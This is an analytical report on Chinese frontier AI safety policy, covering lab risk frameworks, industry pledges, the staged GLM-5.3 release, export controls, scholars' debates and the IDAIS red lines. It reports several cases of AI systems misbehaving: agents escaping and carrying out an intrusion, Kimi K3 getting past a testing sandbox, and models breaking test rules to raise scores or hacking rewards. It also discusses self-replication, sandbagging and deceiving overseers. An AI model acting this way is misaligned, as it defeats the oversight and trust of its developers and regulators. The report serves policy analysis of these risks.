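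Persuasion is also the area most closely tied to the dispute over political speech. The laboratory's definition emphasises hidden or unfair influence, often against the listener's interests, and does not depend on which opinion the model promotes. Foreign testers could accept that definition more readily than a Chinese regulator's list of harmful topics.

Shanghai AI Lab's framework sets yellow lines for self-replication and sandbagging, while OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed both as subjects for research, without thresholds that would require safeguards.

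The disagreement on biological weapons is about how to handle uncertainty. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 under its standard protections, and OpenAI judged that o4-mini had not reached its "High" threshold for biological risk. The Shanghai laboratory included both in its tests of 18 models and could not rule out a yellow result for most of the 18. Yellow is meant as an early warning, so these judgements may be compatible. But when Anthropic could not rule out that its stronger model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the company's threshold, it applied stricter protections. The Shanghai laboratory responded to a similar doubt by calling for more analysis. An international yellow line would need a rule for cases where tests cannot rule out that a model has reached it, because such results are likely to be common.

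The frameworks also set different consequences for a bad result. The Shanghai framework calls for suspending a model in the red zone. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Shanghai AI Lab cannot make any company suspend a model, so this difference does not make Chinese practice stricter.

DeepSeek's own thresholds, published in December 2026, differ from both. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with other developers' models. A model that is weaker in a risk area than the strongest open-weight models goes in the lowest tier, and DeepSeek may publish its weights after a safety assessment. Concordia AI's findings would put V4 Pro 0813 in that tier. The company considers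 red lines more closely in the upper two tiers, but the boundary of the lowest tier rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger open-weight model, so a DeepSeek model could move down a tier without becoming less dangerous.

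## What do Chinese AI companies promise, and what do they do?

Most of China's leading AI developers have promised to test their models before release, but only a few have promised to stop if the tests go badly. DeepSeek first made the testing promise along with 16 other Chinese companies, and published its risk policy almost two years later. Until the second half of 2026, outsiders could see little of what any of the developers did. Zhipu and DeepSeek have since become more open about dangerous capabilities, although no regulator required it. Chinese companies still have more to fear from their regulator for failing to label an AI-made video than for failing to test whether their models help with weapons.

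### Two sets of pledges

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This last promise is close to a red line, although each company sets its own thresholds.

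The domestic pledges are weaker on this point. The AI Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with CAICT, launched its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Under the main terms, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), companies will "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" and keep testing afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. AI Safety in China reports that signatories also promised to fund safety teams and allow outside oversight, but that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds. A company that finds a vulnerability or another risk is supposed to take timely steps to fix it, but neither source describes an Alliance term that requires it to stop work on a model or withhold it.

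Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. It added a promise to assess "the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The phrase does not obviously cover a model that resists its developer, because abuse is something people do with a model.

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. A purely ceremonial pledge would not need this follow-up, but the replies do not appear to be public and the Alliance cannot penalise anyone.

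Compliance with the Seoul pledge is easier to check because it called for a published document. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public safety framework from Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Of the three, only Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had signed the pledge, so it seems to have missed the deadline.

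| Company | Pledges | Public safety framework | Institute's grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Seoul and Alliance | None found in November 2025; has since helped write a proposed one for open-weight models | D |
| DeepSeek | Alliance | None found in November 2025; published a policy in December 2026 | D |
| Alibaba | Alliance | None found in November 2025 | D− |
| MiniMax | Seoul and Alliance | Not assessed | Not graded |
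| ByteDance | Alliance | Not assessed | Not graded |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Not assessed | Not graded |

Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The grades predate everything the Chinese companies did in 2026. They also partly measure what a company publishes, so a developer that tests in private gets little credit for it.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced a new model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights. The company said it needed two more weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

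Z.AI had trained the model for this kind of work by letting it practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing the model card published by the developer, that the model's cyber skills developed faster than planned, most of all in the later stages of an attack. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, the model scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for the previous version and slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, the score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4, though both American models still scored higher.

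Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Anyone may run and modify the model and sell services based on it, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), except that organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering it to others as a service. This condition would cover a large cloud provider but would not stop a criminal gang, which is unlikely to follow the licence. Hardware is probably a bigger obstacle for amateurs, since Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 GB.

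The company admitted that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. It argued that open models also protect people. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

The two-week delay was a real precaution that gave defenders a head start, but many organisations take longer than that to install a security update. Z.AI also had no published threshold of its own, so outsiders could not tell whether any test result would have made it keep the weights private.

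### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others

DeepSeek has moved from private testing towards publication. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that the company had tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without disclosing the results. Such tests may help the developer, but they give nobody else a reason for confidence. In July 2026 the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could get round DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again. Four months later, DeepSeek allowed Concordia AI to publish a critical assessment that DeepSeek had paid for.

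DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods in October. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because the same behavior can lead a model to cheat on a safety test.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and acknowledged that it was not at the frontier. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that the model therefore probably lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, so releasing the weights was reasonable. That argument looked weaker in August, when K3 got past the British institute's sandbox. In late October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi had curbed offensive cyber use. If the limits apply only to Moonshot's own service, they don't affect people who have already downloaded K3 and run it themselves.

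Concordia AI reported in mid-October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. It is unclear whether the department works on catastrophic risk or mainly on content.

Alibaba's public record is mostly research. In January 2025, for example, its scientists showed that a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model learn to supervise them. This research is useful for overseeing advanced AI, but it doesn't commit Alibaba to anything when it releases a model. The company has kept some of its models closed, which leaders of Chinese labs described to Graylin as a business decision. MiniMax has the thinnest record of the six, although it signed both sets of pledges.

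Another Transformer article, *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, finds the safety practices of Chinese companies "much worse" than those of American ones. The article argues for tighter controls on chips, but its judgement was plainly right about published frameworks in late 2025. Z.AI and DeepSeek have since narrowed the gap, but there is much less evidence that the other four companies have.

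### Why they release the weights

Chinese developers release open models mainly for commercial reasons. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explains that they use these models to win users and hope to earn money later from cloud and support services. Graylin and colleagues found that customers in China pay little for text chatbots. A growing share of the labs' revenue therefore comes from abroad. A foreign company may also trust a Chinese model more if it can run the model on its own servers.

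Open release also makes up for a shortage of chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own machines.

The government has its own reasons to approve of open models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, they support China's domestic chip industry and carry its technical standards to developing countries. Lab leaders told Graylin in July that they had felt no official pressure to close their models. But Reuters reported that month that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The proposed restriction may have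 been narrow, or some of the labs may not have heard about it.

Those in China who have written about the danger mostly want rules that vary with a model's risk, not a ban on open release. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, which sets lower thresholds for open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs that officials may adopt a similar idea, "tiered governance" (分级管理). Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy and contributed to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, expects Beijing to prohibit clear misuse and explore risk tiers and pre-release tests, but sees little incentive for a blanket ban.

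In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials did not consider releasing them openly an unacceptable risk. This seems right, but the inference is weaker for later models. GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at writing cyberattacks. The week it launched, security researchers reported that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

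### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of AI technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

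AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries the Reuters account, lists exceptions to the export controls. Foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and companies that export open-source technology would get simplified licences.

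Suppose Z.AI builds a successor to GLM-5.3 that is much better at attacks. It could offer the model to a bank in Singapore through its website without a licence. If it gave the bank a copy to run on the bank's own servers, it might need a licence, or the export might be illegal. To publish the weights, it would presumably have to apply for a licence first, because the controls no longer apply once a model is public, as GLM-5.3 already is.

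This division makes some sense for safety, since a company keeps control of a model it hosts itself. The commerce ministry said the measure was partly meant to prevent misuse, and mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. But the measure is also part of a trade contest with the United States, and China has long complained about American controls of the same kind. It would not restrict a dangerous model that its developer used only inside China.

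How many products the rule covers depends on how officials define "malicious code". In CAICT's tests, amateurs obtained working attack code from ordinary Chinese coding models, so a broad definition could cover most of the industry's products, while a narrow one might cover none. Under either definition, officials would need a test of dangerous capability to apply the rule, and the chatbot standard has never required one.

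So far the practical change is modest. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it appeared. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. That was six days after the draft appeared, too soon for much new safety testing, so registration probably works more as a record than as a review. Concordia AI said the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

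### What a regulator will punish

During 2026 the CAC sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps for making videos and images, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-made content (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Failing a content test can also keep a chatbot off the market. But as of early December 2026, no known Chinese rule penalises developers for failing to test whether their models could help with a biological weapon or escape control. In November, officials described plans for broader standards, but these plans place no requirements on companies.

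Chinese labs put most of their effort into what the rules require, and Graylin and colleagues found that they already consider those rules burdensome. A manager with ten testers and a launch date has an obvious reason to assign them to the test that could block the launch.

American companies have a somewhat stronger legal reason than Chinese ones to consider catastrophic risk. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing it. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, which is small for such companies.

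Chinese developers respond to this criticism by pointing out that they have less computing power than their American rivals. Several told Graylin that American chip controls make the problem worse, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips. The argument has some merit, because when Moonshot cannot serve its paying customers, every chip it uses for testing is one it could have used to serve them. But testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes far less computing power than training it, and more chips would also let a lab build more dangerous models. A shortage of money is also a poor excuse for Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies.

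They can also point out that their models have usually been some months behind the best American ones. By the time a Chinese lab reaches a given level, others have already studied what models of that kind can do, so it has less need to repeat every test. But the earlier American model usually had safeguards that its users could not remove. The lag is also shorter for some dangerous capabilities. In July, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised work by Britain's AI Security Institute on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The gap was smaller on narrow cyber tasks than on broader ones, and the institute warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare.

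Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain a safety policy that sets thresholds and safeguards in advance. They argue that this would fit the prevention and early-warning stages of China's existing emergency system, and that the numerical pass marks in the chatbot standard show regulators are willing to set precise requirements. The new rules would also remove a disadvantage that careful companies now face. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks at its own expense, and its competitors did not have to do the same.

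## What do Chinese scholars disagree about?

Most of the scholars who advise Chinese regulators accept that AI should stay under human control, but they disagree about how soon people could lose that control and whether the Americans who warn of the danger are sincere. Their advice partly determines whether regulators ever require tests for catastrophic risk. The debate intensified sharply in autumn 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies proposed slowing the development of frontier AI. Two senior Chinese scientists publicly rejected the idea, although one of them wants restrictions on any AI that can change its own goals.

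### How close the danger is

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who promoted the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, have both warned about human extinction. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu president now at Tsinghua University, has signed joint warnings with foreign scientists. Zheng Nanning may have had the most important audience, since he briefed the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned at the World AI Conference that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Engineers would have less time to check each new model, and a flaw in one model's goals might pass to its successors.

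The evidence for this view strengthened in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped and carried out an intrusion in July, and Chinese companies began to discuss self-improvement openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

CAICT is not alone in ranking loss of control low, as many Chinese researchers imagine advanced AI developing in a way that makes a sudden loss of control seem remote. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that they tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a rapid explosion of intelligence in software alone. Similarly, people at Chinese labs told Graylin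 that they think of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "smart enough to do human work".

If AI does develop slowly and through robots, regulators will have time to respond to each warning sign. But Qian suspects that each country's vision reflects its current circumstances, and China has a strong robotics industry and too few chips. The chip shortage gives China a reason to hope for slow progress, but it isn't evidence that progress will be slow. AI agents can also escape without robots, as the agents did in July.

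Chinese companies have another reason to worry less. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese labs are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but expect to borrow American work on alignment and security. That plan is reasonable for techniques that American labs publish, but it would not help much if a Chinese model developed a problem that American models don't have, or if American labs kept their best methods secret.

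*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows several years of comments by Huang Tiejun of BAAI and other scientists, and finds them broadly reasonable about the dangers but "somewhat fuzzy" on details. It attributes the vagueness to a lack of tough debate. The argument over slowing down has since provided that debate.

### The case that a slowdown is a trap

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan for slowing down AI. According to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), companies would first accept outside safety assessments. Leading companies in democracies would then coordinate and set common standards, and finally governments with different political systems would seek an agreement. Amodei wanted strict verification because China could gain a geopolitical advantage if it promised to slow down and then didn't.

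He also wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, and he called for tighter controls on chips. Chinese critics focused on these conditions. Liang Huaixin, a security researcher at the University of International Business and Economics, told the state tabloid Global Times that the demands were "framed as about AI safety" but expressed a desire to preserve American advantage. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) also quotes Liu Dian of Fudan University, who argued that audits and safety tests would cost newcomers more than established companies, and so slow competitors more than the leaders.

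Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market. Zhang thought a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Meanwhile, Anthropic was buying huge amounts of computing power. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

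The best evidence for the containment reading is that Amodei's own text makes American leadership a condition. No Chinese official could easily win support at home for an agreement on those terms. The evidence about motives is weaker, because a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, and none of these arguments shows that the models are safe. Later events also count against Ma's prediction. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and clean up its training data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had slowed down too.

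Other Chinese writers accepted that AI is dangerous but objected to the people issuing the warnings. In DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, the commentator She Zongming compared AI to a manual of secret techniques in a martial-arts novel by Jin Yong. Fighters kill one another over the manual until a master, Wang Chongyang, wins it in a contest, locks it away and forbids even his own disciples to study it. She Zongming agreed that advanced AI is dangerous in much the same way, but objected that Amodei, unlike Wang, sells the manual for a living and that the rival schools do not accept him as a judge. On this view, restraint is still justified, but it needs a more neutral arbiter.

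Some foreign relations specialists are more willing to work with the Americans. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University distinguishes the areas where China and the United States compete on AI, such as chips and export controls, from the risks they share, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he proposes that the two governments name the departments responsible and agree which incidents they must report to each other. His colleague Zhou Bo suggests a crisis channel with clear conditions for using it. China could adopt either proposal without believing that Amodei is sincere or accepting a permanent American lead.

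Some analysis combines both views. In May, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interpreted the American interest in "guardrails" partly as a contest over global norms, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he wanted to spread American values through them. But it also called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. It noted that Bessent had emphasized keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists, a threat both countries could agree on.

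### What the Hong Kong panel disagreed about

On 2 December 2026, three of China's best-known AI advisers discussed the slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He told the forum that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI because of "one concern or another". But he would make an exception for systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives.

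That exception could be very large. A model that improves itself might well do both things, and Faisal reports that the panel agreed the industry was already dealing with self-improvement. TC260 has described models that broke the rules of a test to raise their scores. If Gao's restrictions covered that behaviour, they could apply to some of the strongest models now in use, even though he opposes a general slowdown.

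Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than a few chief executives. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not stopped technical progress. However, a manufacturer must show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, whereas no Chinese rule yet requires a developer to show that a model will shut down when ordered to. Market forces also reward airlines for avoiding crashes, which customers would notice, but are less likely to reward a lab for finding a hidden flaw before anyone else does.

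Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, was more cautious, warning that leading developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. This is the most serious difficulty for Gao's position, because to restrict only the dangerous systems, a regulator needs somebody to identify them in time. It is also a problem for Amodei, because a developer that cannot recognise the limit will not know when to slow down.

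Faisal's account, which relays the South China Morning Post, includes no endorsement of a slowdown from any of the three. The nearest Chinese equivalent is probably the call for caution about superintelligence in the World Internet Conference's November report. It would put a condition on one kind of research and bind countries that are behind as much as those that are ahead.

### What an AI law would require of developers

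Governance scholars have written some of these ideas into draft AI laws, and the two best-known drafts differ on when the state should step in. A model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, first published in 2023, would require a permit to develop or offer any AI on a "negative list" and let companies work more freely on everything else. A 2024 draft from a group led by Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, would instead put extra safety duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain scale.

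The negative list could be much stricter for a frontier developer, because officials could refuse permission before training began, but that depends entirely on what they put on the list. The "critical AI" approach would let the developer proceed while managing the risks. It would cover a very large model even if nobody had yet thought of a specific danger, but it might miss a smaller model trained to write cyberattacks.

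In 2025 scholars updated one expert draft to protect whistleblowers and widen the scope of ethics reviews, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Whistleblower protection could matter a good deal for catastrophic risk, because when a developer keeps its tests private, an employee may be the only person able to tell a regulator that a model failed one.

China's legislature has since seemed less interested in passing a single AI law. Zhang argued in People's Daily and Legal Daily that the approach was "evolving, not stalling", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* paraphrased her. She expects lawmakers to add AI to laws they are already revising, such as the one on road traffic. This is faster, and it lets officials who know about traffic write the rules for self-driving cars. But no existing law is an obvious place for rules on general-purpose models that might help with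 a weapon or resist their operators. Scholars have not given up on a broader law, and *AI Safety in China* covered expert drafts again in October 2026.

### How freely scholars speak, and who listens

Chinese scholars can evidently disagree in public about how dangerous AI is. She Zongming's column defended the substance of Amodei's fears two days after the Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering. Zeng Yi has talked about extinction for years and still leads a municipal safety institute. The analysts Global Times quoted in September all supported the ministry, but readers cannot tell whether everyone agreed or the editors left out dissenters. Disputing the Party's control of political content is far riskier, so silence on that subject is poor evidence of agreement.

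The influence of scholars on policy is harder to trace. CnAISDA is the clearest case, because its founders campaigned for a Chinese institute and the government then backed one. Zheng Nanning's warning about self-improvement may also have influenced policy. He raised the issue in July 2025, TC260 put it in the preface to Framework 3.0 in September 2026, and in November an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, AI scientists around the world had begun to worry about self-improvement by then, so officials may have got the idea elsewhere. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

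Zhang Linghan's case is similar. After she described a strategy of adding AI to existing laws, the legislature added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law. She may have persuaded someone, or may have been explaining a decision officials had already made. Publication in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, fits either explanation.

Some ideas have had less influence. In 2025 an international relations scholar at Tongji University proposed treating existential risk from AI as a national security issue. The Minister of State Security did not include loss of control among the six headings of his September 2026 essay, which would have been an obvious place to adopt the proposal. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged in 2025 that many academic discussions had limited influence on policymaking. That still seems right for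 binding rules, though scholars have more influence over guidance.

Chinese scholars face little public pressure to be more cautious. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report from The New York Times, describes warnings of doom as remote and "distinctly Western" to many people in China. A Lawfare article similarly argues that AI meets less resistance there than in the United States. These are observers' judgements, not poll results, and people who like using AI may still want strict rules for it.

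### Is the real tension between control and speed?

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, argues that the main tension in China is between control and speed. The Party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy but fears that it will weaken the Party's command over information and social order. In the United States, Lee argues, the debate is about safety and speed, or how fast models should improve compared with our ability to test and secure them.

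Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC in the camp that favors control, and the industry and planning ministries in the camp that favors speed. China's "AI+" plan aims for AI agents and intelligent devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee acknowledges that the division is imperfect because the two camps' work overlaps. A smaller community of specialists worries about loss of control over AI, but Lee thinks it has far less authority than either camp.

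This describes the ministries well and suggests why some officials might be less afraid of runaway AI. The Straits Times imagines Beijing responding by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Such confidence is reasonable for a system that runs only in Chinese data centres, but much less so for an open-weight model with copies abroad or a foreign agent that attacks Chinese networks.

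Lee's account fits the scholars less well. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, Lee asks whose control he means, and for the security minister the answer is plainly the Party's. But Gao Wen and Xue Lan were arguing about AI that rewrites its own objectives and developers who fail to anticipate it, risks that are not specific to China or its censorship.

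## What have scientists from China and the West agreed in unofficial dialogues?

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, some of China's most senior AI scientists and their Western colleagues signed a list of five red lines, things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The meeting was the second of five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Several Chinese signatories later helped found CnAISDA. Similar language has since appeared in official texts, though it is much harder to show that the dialogues were the reason.

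### Ditchley Park: red lines without a list

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Their statement appears in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre. Four of the signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of BAAI. They didn't propose specific red lines, but they asked governments to define them and to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

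They also wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and derived models. China's filing rules for chatbots set no such threshold.

The English and Chinese versions differ slightly on the regulators' role. In the English version, developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. In the Chinese version, they must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licensing requirement.

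### The five Beijing red lines

BAAI co-hosted the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 13 signatories from Chinese institutions. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and BAAI's Huang Tiejun signed for the first time, as did people from Chinese AI companies, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research.

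IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes each red line in one or two sentences, so what each one covers depends a good deal on single words.

The line on replication and improvement rules out any system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. Because it concerns ability, a model can cross it without trying to escape. The two open-weight models in the Fudan study had permission to copy themselves but no human help, so they probably crossed it, unless the software that the researchers gave them counts as assistance. Improvement is harder to judge. If a company approves a year of automated research and an engineer occasionally restarts a server, it is unclear whether a human has approved and assisted each improvement. This now matters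 in practice because Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the statement, wants its next model to be fully self-training.

On power seeking, the signatories agreed that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This restricts a system's behaviour, but how much it restricts depends on what counts as "unduly". An agent gains a little power whether it gets access to another folder by asking an administrator or takes the access without asking. Most people would object only to the second, but the statement contains no test for telling them apart.

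The weapons line applies to systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. "Substantially" needs a baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine. "Actors" includes governments, so a nuclear power that used AI to design a better warhead would cross the line as written. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that restriction.

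Under the cyberattack red line, no system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or ...". This would allow a model that writes malware for a criminal to run. The signatories set no figure for "serious". OpenAI's agents carried out their July 2026 intrusion without a human attacker, but whether they crossed this line depends on how much damage they were capable of doing.

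The red line on deception protects the other four. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. Lying to users or fooling a tester once does not cross this line. It is the hardest line to check because a model that has crossed it will have convinced its testers that it has not.

The signatories said developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. They also proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Losing that access would be a serious penalty for China, whose AI companies increasingly earn their money abroad.

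### Venice: how to enforce the lines

In September 2024 the group met in Venice to work out how to keep systems from crossing the Beijing lines. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and two researchers from Shanghai AI Lab were among the new Chinese signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

The first is for emergency preparedness. Each country's safety authority would register advanced models, collect incident reports and prepare contingency plans. An international body would bring these authorities together, and they would agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that require a response. Much of this work could begin before anyone agrees on how close the danger is.

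Under the second proposal, models below an "early-warning threshold", much like the yellow lines in Shanghai, would need only limited testing. Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent experts might have to approve the safety case before the developer could train the model further or deploy it.

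If testers spend a month trying to make a model help with a nerve agent and fail, the developer can release it under ordinary testing. A safety case would also have to explain why no one else will succeed, including people with more time and better jailbreaks. The Venice signatories admitted that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. Regulators who took the safety case requirement literally might therefore have to hold back the strongest models until it did, which would amount to a conditional pause.

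Third, the signatories proposed research on verification, so that states could eventually check each other's claims as well as those of their own developers. They wanted its funding to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development.

### Shanghai and London: dangers in the present

By the fourth meeting, which Shanghai AI Lab and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted in July 2025, the scientists had come to see deception as a current problem. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for behavioural red lines that others can verify, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

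Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked for CAICT, which is part of the industry ministry. A co-founder of the AI developer StepFun also signed. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, took part but is not listed as a signatory, though two of his researchers are.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. This time the scientists focused on misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. They predicted that within a year, people with minimal capacity would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and that biological misuse would follow. They mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger, and said the cyber problem should serve as a warning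 of it.

The London proposals are more specific than the earlier ones. Governments and developers would set thresholds for cyber capability under a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Reaching a threshold would trigger tests and, where necessary, a delayed release. Developers would give defenders early access. Developers releasing open weights would filter dangerous biology out of the training data, and companies that synthesise DNA would have to screen orders. The scientists said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

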